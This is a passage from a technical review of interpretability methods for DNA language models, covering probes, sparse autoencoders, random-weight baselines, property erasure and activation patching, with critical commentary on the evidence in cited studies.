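An invented example shows how ordinary statistics can produce such a gap. Suppose the shift at layer A is the sum of a contextual effect and a letter effect. The contextual effect averages 1 unit higher for harmful variants, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The letter effect comes from swapping one letter for another, is unrelated to harm, and has a standard deviation of 1. A neighbouring layer has exactly the same values as A, and a shallow layer, B, contains only the letter effect. These assumptions give the following results.

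| Layers given to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| A | 0.74 |
| B | 0.50 |
| A and its copy | 0.74 |
| A, its copy and B | 0.92 |
| The copy and B | 0.92 |

Layer A is the best single layer, but removing it does not lower the AUROC because its neighbour can replace it. Removing layer B lowers the AUROC by 0.18, even though B is useless alone, because the classifier uses B to subtract the letter effect. A shallow layer in the Nucleotide Transformer whose removal lowers performance could have the same role as B.

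"Load-bearing" therefore describes the classifier that Cho, Kim and Kim trained on the shifts. Removing a number from that classifier leaves the DNA model unchanged, so the test cannot show which layers the DNA model relies on. The agreement with SHAP cannot show this either, because both methods analyse the same classifier.

In the Nucleotide Transformer, a single number from a middle layer had an AUROC 0.049 higher than a classifier using all 1,024 coordinates of the mean-pooled last layer. If the AUROCs come from all 8,008 variants and the classes are balanced, each has a standard error below 0.007, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the two methods differ in layer, pooling and number of features, any of which could be responsible. Mean pooling dilutes a change at one token, and a classifier with 1,024 inputs can overfit, so the result does not show that the last layer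 lacks the information.

In Evo 2, mean pooling was competitive with the shifts from all layers combined. Cho, Kim and Kim conclude that the usual pooling of the last layer wastes information specifically in masked models. Another possible explanation is that Evo 2 reads in one direction, so a variant can affect the states at its own position and at later ones. The shift at the variant misses the later effects, while a mean over the whole window includes them. Measuring the shifts at later positions as well would distinguish the two explanations.

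Both shift measures could reflect simpler cues. At layer 0 of Evo 2, the shift can take only six values, one for each pair of letters, but these may already predict harm to some extent because some substitutions are more common among harmful variants. A useful baseline would predict harm from the letter change, the codon position and the variant's class together, with whole genes held out for testing.

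### Sparse autoencoders

Settling depth and shift size compress a layer into one number per position. A sparse autoencoder instead expands the layer into many numbers, most of them zero, in the hope that each one corresponds to something recognisable. It has an encoder that turns a hidden state $h$ into features $f$, and a decoder that reconstructs the state from them:

$$f = \sigma(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d.$$

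Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$, while $\sigma$ keeps only the largest features. Each feature adds its own fixed vector, a column of $W_d$, to the reconstruction. Because only a few features can be active at once, the autoencoder reconstructs $h$ best if each one represents a pattern that recurs in the data.

Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 26 of the 7-billion-parameter model. It expands the 4,096 numbers at each position into 32,768 features and keeps an average of 64 (0.2%) active. They trained it on the hidden states of 1 billion letters from bacteria, archaea and eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus). Its two matrices contain 268 million weights, far more than any probe discussed so far, but their training used no biological labels.

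Researchers use labels afterwards, to look for features that match an annotation. Brixi and colleagues scored every feature against coding sequence, introns and the two ends of exons on 50 stretches of human chromosome 1. A feature's score was the sum of its activations at letters inside the annotated region, minus three times the sum of its activations at letters outside. They inspected the top 20 by eye, picked one for each annotation, and calculated precision, recall and F1 on 1,000 human genes.

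Two of the researchers' choices in this procedure could inflate the scores. They searched for exon starts using the first 50 letters of each exon, but after looking at where the feature was active, they chose to count only the first 25 as correct in the scoring. Picking the best of 32,768 features also favours those that score well by chance. If the scores were pure noise, the highest would be about 4.1 standard deviations above the mean. Selecting the feature and the definition on some chromosomes and scoring on others would remove both problems.

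F1 also depends on how common the annotation is. A feature active everywhere has an F1 of 0.67 for an annotation covering half of the letters, but 0.02 for one covering 1%. A high score may also reflect something trivial. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* counts a HyenaDNA feature as active above 0.15 and compares its activity letter by letter with transcription factor binding sites. One feature closely follows the letter C, which a probe could read directly from the input.

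Some Evo 2 features are harder to explain so simply. One is active at the last letter of an exon, before the model has reached the GT, so the model must predict the intron from the preceding sequence. Another becomes active after mutations that shift the reading frame or create an early stop codon, but not after most other changes. To detect a shifted frame, a model must track how the letters group into codons, which k-mer counts over the whole sequence barely reveal. Brixi and colleagues found this feature using 100 sequences and scored it on 500 others, which makes the result more trustworthy than the exon scores.

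An outside group tested the feature in *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, which are stretches of viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes. The feature marked prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active outside prophages. Its average MCC was 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a neural-network classifier trained on Evo 2's states. That is impressive for a single feature that the autoencoder learned without labels, although it was chosen using one annotation.

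The feature's name may still be too simple. It was also active on CRISPR spacers, which are short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store between identical repeats. The feature stayed active when Brixi and colleagues scrambled the spacers, so they infer that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses rather than memorising viral sequences. But a scrambled spacer no longer contains viral sequence, so at these sites the feature appears to respond to the arrangement of repeats and spacers.

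### What the features say about depth

The focus on layer 26 does not show that biological features are clearest there. Goodfire, the interpretability company that collaborated on the work, writes in *Interpreting Evo 2* that it tried several layers and chose the one with the most interesting features "on an initial inspection". Layer 26 also did best in two of the probe studies described earlier. Goodfire suggests that useful features can appear so late in Evo 2 because choosing among four letters takes fewer final layers than choosing among thousands of words. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by varying the vocabulary.

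*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) made a more systematic comparison, mainly using Evo 2. Autoencoder features matched human annotations better than the raw embeddings in 42 of 55 evaluations, and 26 features had an F1 above 0.7. Features from intermediate layers matched particularly well. Training the autoencoder on several species and on longer sequences also improved the matches, so a layer's score depends partly on the autoencoder's training data. A comparison across layers is fair only if every autoencoder is trained on the same data and has the same size and number of active features.

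Autoencoder features may also outperform raw embeddings partly because there are more of them to choose from. The dictionary in Brixi and colleagues, for example, has eight times as many features as Evo 2 has coordinates. A good control would use the same number of random directions, with the same share active at each position. If the trained features still did better, the advantage would come from the patterns the autoencoder learned rather than from the number of candidates.

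Studies of other models show no consistent ordering of features by depth. *Decode-gLM* (2025) trained autoencoders on several layers and sizes of the Nucleotide Transformer and found features for more than 100 annotations. *Hidden State Genomics* covered all 24 layers of Nucleotide Transformer v2, but the correlations between features and annotations were inconsistent across layers. The motif features in *Learning monosemantic features in multitask DNA regulatory sequence models* come only from Borzoi's early convolutional layers.

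*Decode-gLM* has no depth result, but it shows a use for features that a fixed set of probes might miss. One feature matched an enhancer from cytomegalovirus, although the model's developers had excluded viral genomes from the training data. The study traced the signal to contamination in the reference databases. Laboratories often build this enhancer into engineered DNA, which is one way it could get into other organisms' published genomes.

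### Features in untrained networks

A feature may match an annotation because of what the model learned in training, or because the input has structure that any network would pass on. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training autoencoders on Pythia, a family of English language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Another language model then described each sampled feature and used the description to predict which words in new examples activated the feature.

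In the larger models, these judgements were about as accurate for random networks as for trained ones. Reconstruction quality was often similar too. The scores fell to near chance only when Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, which destroyed the link between a word and its representation.

This is partly because random weights can preserve sparse structure. Suppose an input is $x = Dz$, where only a few entries of $z$ are nonzero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which combines different vectors using the same sparse $z$. An autoencoder may then recover features of the input that are very easy to describe, such as single words.

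Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random models that the scores did not show. They measured the entropy of the words on which each feature was most active, which is zero for a feature active on only one word. The entropy rose with depth in trained models, so features in later layers were less tied to particular words, but it stayed low in random models.

*Decode-gLM* reports that probing a randomly initialised Nucleotide Transformer confirmed that its features were learned during pretraining. This finding is compatible with that of Heap and colleagues, although the two seem to conflict, because the studies tested different claims. Heap and colleagues tested whether features are easy to describe, and a feature for one token passes that test in any network. *Decode-gLM* tested whether information about specific biological annotations depends on training. A random network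 can pass the first test and fail the second. Heap and colleagues also say that autoencoders may still capture more from trained models than from random ones.

For DNA, the need for an untrained baseline depends on the annotation. In the Nucleotide Transformer, a feature for the token TATAAA would match some TATA boxes even with random weights, whenever the tokenizer split the sequence at both ends of the motif. No single token can identify a viral enhancer hundreds of bases long, although an untrained transformer's activations still carry information about the composition of its window. With more than 100 annotations, a single statement that features were learned is too coarse, so the comparison should give a score for each annotation at each layer. This is particularly important because *Tokenization to Transfer* found untrained DNA models to be strong baselines on many tasks.

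The results of comparing a trained model with an untrained one also depend on how the untrained weights are chosen. In Pythia, copies with random weights that kept the mean and variance of each trained matrix resembled the trained model more than its initial weights did. A baseline that uses the initial weights may therefore be too easy to beat. Brixi and colleagues report neither kind of untrained baseline for their Evo 2 features, so their motif matches are weaker evidence of learning than the frameshift feature.

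The entropy measure could also be adapted to study how features change with depth in DNA models, without annotations. With 6-mer tokens, entropy would range from 0 bits for a feature active on only one token to 12 bits for a feature active equally across all 4,096. In a single-letter model such as Evo 2, the maximum would be 2 bits, so a researcher would have to use the k-mer ending at each active position instead. If entropy rose with depth in the trained model but not in its untrained copies, that would be evidence that training makes later features less dependent on short local sequence. But features that respond only to GC content would also have high entropy, so the analysis would need sequences matched for composition.

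## Interventions that test whether the model uses what a probe finds

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that a layer contains information about a property in a form the probe can extract. The model may never use that information. For example, information about a motif from layer 3 of a transformer can still be readable at layer 20 even if nothing after layer 3 uses it. To test whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to change the hidden states and check whether the model's predictions change.

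### Readable without being needed

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a probe can find a property that did not help the model with its task. They studied models that judge whether one English sentence follows from another, and trained some of them only on pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help. They then froze the models and trained probes to tell past from present in other sentences. For one recurrent network, the probe was 82.8% accurate, compared with 82.9% when the network had trained on equally many pairs of mixed tense and 50% for guessing. The probe could not have memorised individual verbs, because the verbs in its test set did not occur in its training set.

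Most of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the full data, but starting from random word vectors, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to 61.4%. Training on a task that did not need tense had left the pretrained information in place. A DNA model fine-tuned to recognise promoters could likewise retain information about splice sites that it does not use to predict promoters.

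### Erasing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly, by removing a property from the hidden states. In the splice-donor example, with a masked model, a simple version of their test would have four steps:

1. Hide the four letters after each GT, run the model, and fit a linear probe to the layer 10 states at the G to separate donors from decoys. Scale its weights to a vector $\hat w$ of length 1.
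2. Run the model again, but replace each of those states with $h' = h - (h \cdot \hat w)\hat w$ and let the later layers continue from there. The original probe now gives every window the same score.
3. Measure how much less probability the model gives to the true hidden letters, which at a donor are often AAGT.
4. Repeat with random directions in place of $\hat w$, since any change to the states may do some damage.

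One direction rarely contains everything a probe could use. Elazar and colleagues therefore used iterative nullspace projection, which fits a probe, removes its directions, and repeats both steps on what is left. They stopped when no linear probe was more than one percentage point more accurate than always giving the most common label.

They applied it to the final hidden states of BERT and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. The words were visible in the input, so accuracy started at 94%. All values except the number of directions are percentages.

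| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
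| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can easily read phrase boundaries from these states, but removing them does not lower accuracy, so the output step apparently does not use them. Removing parts of speech does lower accuracy. When Elazar and colleagues supplied the true tags from the 12-tag set alongside the states from which they had been erased, and retrained the output step, accuracy returned to 97%, which suggests that the missing tags caused the drop.

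Elazar and colleagues concluded that BERT needs grammatical relations, but their evidence does not fully support this. They removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's states, which destroys nearly everything, and removing random directions instead did almost as much damage. When they repeated the experiment with the words hidden, both removals gave the same accuracy, 4.67%. They also found no correlation between how accurately a probe predicts a property and how much damage removing that property does, but they tested only six properties, too few to rule out a strong correlation.

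An average effect can hide where a property matters. When words were hidden from the model, removing the 12 tags reduced accuracy from 43% to 34% on nouns but from 78% to 4% on conjunctions. A DNA study should therefore measure the effect at the few letters the property ought to predict, because averaging over a 400-letter window would dilute it a hundredfold.

They also removed properties from earlier layers. When the words were visible, probes read parts of speech from every layer with over 80% accuracy, but removing this information did the most damage at layer 11 of 12. When the words were hidden, removal did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes read parts of speech accurately only towards the last layers. The layer where a probe worked best was therefore not a reliable indication of where the model depended on the property.

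Later layers can also rebuild information that a researcher removes. When the input words were visible and a property was removed from any of the first seven layers, new probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. The procedure removes only what linear probes can read, and later layers can convert what remains back into linear form. If an early removal does little damage, the model may therefore have recovered the property.

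### Removing one direction leaves the property readable

Many studies still remove only the direction of a single probe. *Refit the Probe* shows why this cannot establish whether the model needs a property. Suppose a layer stores a label $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe uses the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can read the label perfectly. The model's accuracy falls sharply if the rest of the model reads the first copy, but doesn't change if it reads the second. The layer still contains the label in both cases, so neither result shows what the model would do without the label.

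The study trained five kinds of four-layer network with 128-dimensional states on three tasks: tracking whether a string contained an odd number of ones so far, the result of a series of permutations, or the nesting depth of brackets. Four random seeds for each combination gave 60 networks. In 58 of them, removing one direction left refitted probes within 0.02 of their original accuracy (rescaled so that chance is 0). In the bracket task, the transformer could lose close to a third of its accuracy above chance while a new probe recovered the depth as well as before. In the other two tasks, the loss from removing one direction was at most 4.9%.

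Iterative removal gave a very different answer. The table shows the share of above-chance accuracy that the networks lost, averaged over seeds.

| Task and network | Directions removed | Loss with probe directions | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even, transformer | 96 | 95% | 0.1% |
| Odd or even, Mamba | 72 | 46% | 0% |
| Permutations, transformer | 96 | 97% | 4% |
| Permutations, Mamba | 97 | 97% | 1% |
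| Bracket depth, transformer | 32 | 83% | 4% |
| Bracket depth, transformer | 100 | 93% | 59% |

Mamba is a state-space model. The two bracket rows show that removing any 100 of 128 dimensions is destructive, so the random control must remove the same number of directions as the intervention being tested, and that number should be the same in every network compared.

The study concludes that the networks depend on these representations. That is plausible but less surprising than it sounds, because the probes predicted the same labels that the networks had learned to output, and for the first two tasks the chosen layer was almost always the last. If no linear probe can recover the label from that layer, a linear output step can hardly do so either. The same test would be more informative on a DNA language model, which outputs letters rather than donor labels.

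Some results also fail the study's own check. In one recurrent network, a new probe still distinguished odd from even with 86% accuracy after 100 directions were removed, although the network had lost 97% of its above-chance accuracy. Because the probe could still recover the label, the network's loss of accuracy does not show that it needed the label. In one Mamba seed, by contrast, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe to chance but did not lower the network's accuracy, presumably because the network recovered the label from a nonlinear form.

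Erasure becomes harder as models get wider. In fine-tuned language models with 768-dimensional states, only 4 of 16 runs reduced the probe to chance before reaching the limit of 256 erased directions. The Nucleotide Transformer v2 has even wider states, with 1,024 dimensions.

*Refit the Probe* also compared layers, but only by removing single directions. For bracket depth in the 12-layer Pythia, probes did best at the last layer, but removing a direction reduced performance most four layers earlier, by 30 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 19 points across seeds. The paper rightly treats this drop as a measure of each layer's sensitivity to losing one direction, which does not show where the model uses bracket depth.

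### Effects on the model and on an added classifier

*Hidden State Genomics* intervened on autoencoder features of the Nucleotide Transformer v2. Labelling the features by their correlation with known annotations had given inconsistent results across the model's 24 layers, so the study chose features using graphs instead. It built one graph for DNA that binds cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug, and another for DNA that does not, each linking sequences to the features active on them. Features central to only one graph became candidates for intervention. The researchers edited these features, decoded them back into hidden states, and evaluated the result with a convolutional network that predicts binding.

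Changing a feature that suppresses the binding signal could make the prediction collapse, while changing features associated with binding shifted it cumulatively, depending on which other binding features were present. This difference may reflect the convolutional network more than the Nucleotide Transformer, which predicts letters and has no output for drug binding. An added classifier can rely on features that the language model does not use. Similarly, the layers that Cho, Kim and Kim call "load-bearing" are important to their classifier but not necessarily to the model.

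The study infers that DNA language models represent local constraints better than complex regulatory logic. Its binding task was unlikely to contradict this, because cisplatin attaches mainly to adjacent G's. Comparing how well the models represent the two would also require a task that depends on distant sequence.

Ali (2026), in *Causal dictionary learning reveals and validates transcription-factor binding features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the Nucleotide Transformer and DNABERT-2 and tested whether the models' predictions depend on the resulting features. Ali first matched features to motifs with position weight matrices, but GC content and repetitive sequence caused hundreds of false matches. Ali then compared bound and unbound sites of similar composition, removed individual features while the model ran, and recorded how much its predicted probabilities changed. For each combination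 of model and transcription factor (CTCF, GATA1 or REST), between 7 and 14 of the 15 features tested passed. Features chosen at random and features tested with scrambled binding labels showed no effect.

This is the best evidence so far that a DNA language model's predictions depend on features related to binding. It is weaker evidence for Ali's conclusion that the model represents binding in a particular cell type, because the models receive only DNA, which does not indicate the cell type. The models may respond to neighbouring motifs that are more common at bound sites. Removing a feature that is more active at bound sites will also tend to change predictions more at those sites, whatever the feature represents. The random features would be a stronger control if they were as active as the tested features on the same sequences. Ali reports the results by model and transcription factor, so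 it is unclear whether the effects differ between layers.

### Patching one run into another

Activation patching compares layers without a probe direction. The researcher runs the model on a normal ("clean") sequence and on a corrupted one, for example with a motif mutated, and stores the hidden states. The researcher then runs the corrupted sequence again but inserts the clean state at one layer and position. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) measures the effect as the change in a chosen output score. Let $m_0$ be the score of the corrupted run, $m_1$ that of the clean run and $m_\ell$ that of the run patched at layer $\ell$. The effect is then $m_\ell - m_0$, and the share restored is

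$$\frac{m_\ell - m_0}{m_1 - m_0}.$$ Every combination of layer and position needs another run. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses "interchange intervention" for the same operation and notes that some papers also call removals patching.

Patching tests whether a state is enough to restore a prediction, and erasure tests whether the model needs it. The results can differ. In *Refit the Probe*, patching the state at one late layer of a pretrained Mamba restored 97.5% of the output difference on the odd-or-even task, but removing any single direction at that layer did not hurt performance.

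*MINTS*, a small open-source project from 2026, patched each of the 144 attention heads in DNABERT-2. In the promoter test, which replaced TATAAA with GCGCGC in 327 sequences, the most effective head was in layer 4 and restored 140% of the difference. In the test on 500 splice donors, the most effective head was in layer 1 and restored 55%.

These numbers do not show that the model uses donors earlier than TATA boxes. The measured output appears to be the score of a trained probe, which is a classifier added to the model. Each result also comes from the best of 144 heads, and on a single promoter the best head was in layer 7. The mutation replaces six A's and T's with G's and C's, and GC content alone identified these promoters almost as well as the probe did (an AUROC of 0.896 against 0.914), so the layer 4 head may have restored information about base composition rather than the motif.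 Replacing TATAAA with AAATAT would destroy the motif without changing the base composition.

The few other layer comparisons in regulatory models address different questions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Causal, Lineage-Specific Context Features in Chromatin Foundation Models* studied cell context, rather than motifs or distant relations, in EpiBERT, a model of chromatin data. It found 57 features in an early layer and 215 in a late one that distinguish laboratory-grown cells from tissue. Removing such features had a large effect, and shifting the model's states towards the other context closed 11.2% of the difference in predictions, 4.5 times as much as a random shift.

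*Beyond Conditional Computation* (2026) comes closer to the expected order. It adds Gengram, a memory module for short sequence patterns, to a DNA model. In the example it analyses, Gengram changed the hidden states most at a run of T's or a gene boundary in layers 3 and 6, and inside the gene in deeper layers. But a large change to a hidden state does not show that the prediction depends on that change, and the paper says that the match with motifs does not prove causal necessity.

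No published study appears to have used patching or removal to compare motifs with distant effects across the layers of a DNA language model or a sequence-to-function model. *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* lists such methods as ways to test whether any part of a DNA language model implements rules about motif position.

Enformer would allow a direct test of the layer at which information from a distant enhancer reaches the promoter. For each validated enhancer, the researcher runs the model once with the enhancer intact and once with its sequence shuffled. After each attention layer, the researcher copies states from the intact run into the shuffled run, in one test around the enhancer and in another around the promoter. Patching the enhancer should restore the prediction until the promoter has received the information, and patching the promoter should restore it from then on. As a check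 on the procedure, patching the promoter before the first attention layer should restore nothing for enhancers beyond the reach of the convolutions. Patching both locations separately after each of the 11 attention layers would take 11,484 runs for the 522 enhancers that Karollus and colleagues used.

A motif inside the promoter would give no such crossover, because its information stays in place and patching the promoter's states restores it at every layer. Patching tracks movement between positions, so a study of motif depth would also need erasure. Another obstacle is that shuffling these enhancers changes Enformer's predictions so little that dividing by the change makes the share restored unstable. Splice donors and acceptors in yeast introns might be easier to start with, since DNA language models show strong dependencies between them.

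### Abnormal states and redundancy

An intervention can damage the model simply by creating a state that the model never computes itself. If the donor coordinate normally lies between 4 and 9, setting it to 0 gives it a value that even decoys don't have. Setting it to the decoy average would be a milder change. Random directions are a weak control for this problem because states vary little along most of them. *Refit the Probe* therefore also removed random directions with variation within 20% of the probe direction's. Removing these lowered above-chance accuracy by at most 0.4%, so the size of the change did not explain the damage from removing single probe directions.

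Patching inserts states that the model computed itself, but it combines them with states from a different run. *MINTS* acknowledges that its 140% restoration may result from such a mismatch. *Refit the Probe* cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which patching a few directions changed the output through a normally inactive pathway, so the model only seemed to use the feature being tested.

Removing part of a model can also cause large damage even if that part has little to do with the property. In *Structure is not mechanism*, Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) removed single rows of weights that produce unusually large activations, in 16 text models and six DNA models. The models' own training loss changed by between −0.8% and +699%. In the DNA model GENERator, restoring the row's contribution at the start-of-sequence token alone repaired nearly all the damage. That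 token contains no DNA, so the damage is little evidence about any motif.

Redundancy causes the opposite error. If a model can read a property from either of two copies, removing one has no effect, so testing each copy separately would suggest that neither matters. Tzanakakis and colleagues found a pair of rows in DNABERT-2 whose joint removal did more damage than the sum of their separate removals. *Mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models* reports that patching effects also aren't additive in single-cell models, which work with gene activity instead of sequence, and that the discrepancy is large enough to undermine rankings of components. Removing groups of features or layers together would reveal some of this redundancy, but the number of possible groups grows quickly.

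The result of an intervention on sparse autoencoder features may depend on the autoencoder as much as on the model. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) removed features tied to single words in language models. With one family of autoencoders, the word usually remained readable at the same layer, while features from other families mattered more. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) trained 15 autoencoders on one model. Their features all steered the output better than random directions, but the differences between random seeds were larger than the effect under study, and good reconstruction did not predict good steering. A layer comparison in a DNA model would therefore need several autoencoders at each layer.

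A null result also needs evidence that the intervention could have worked. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) removed the attention heads that best matched known gene regulation, and the model's score changed by only −0.0002. One of three random sets of heads changed it by a statistically significant 0.0028, so the best-matching heads seem to have been dispensable. But removing every head in layer 14 changed the score by 0.0000. That layer may be redundant, or the intervention may not have reached the output. Replacing the layer's states with noise would distinguish the two, because the score should change if later steps receive the edited states.
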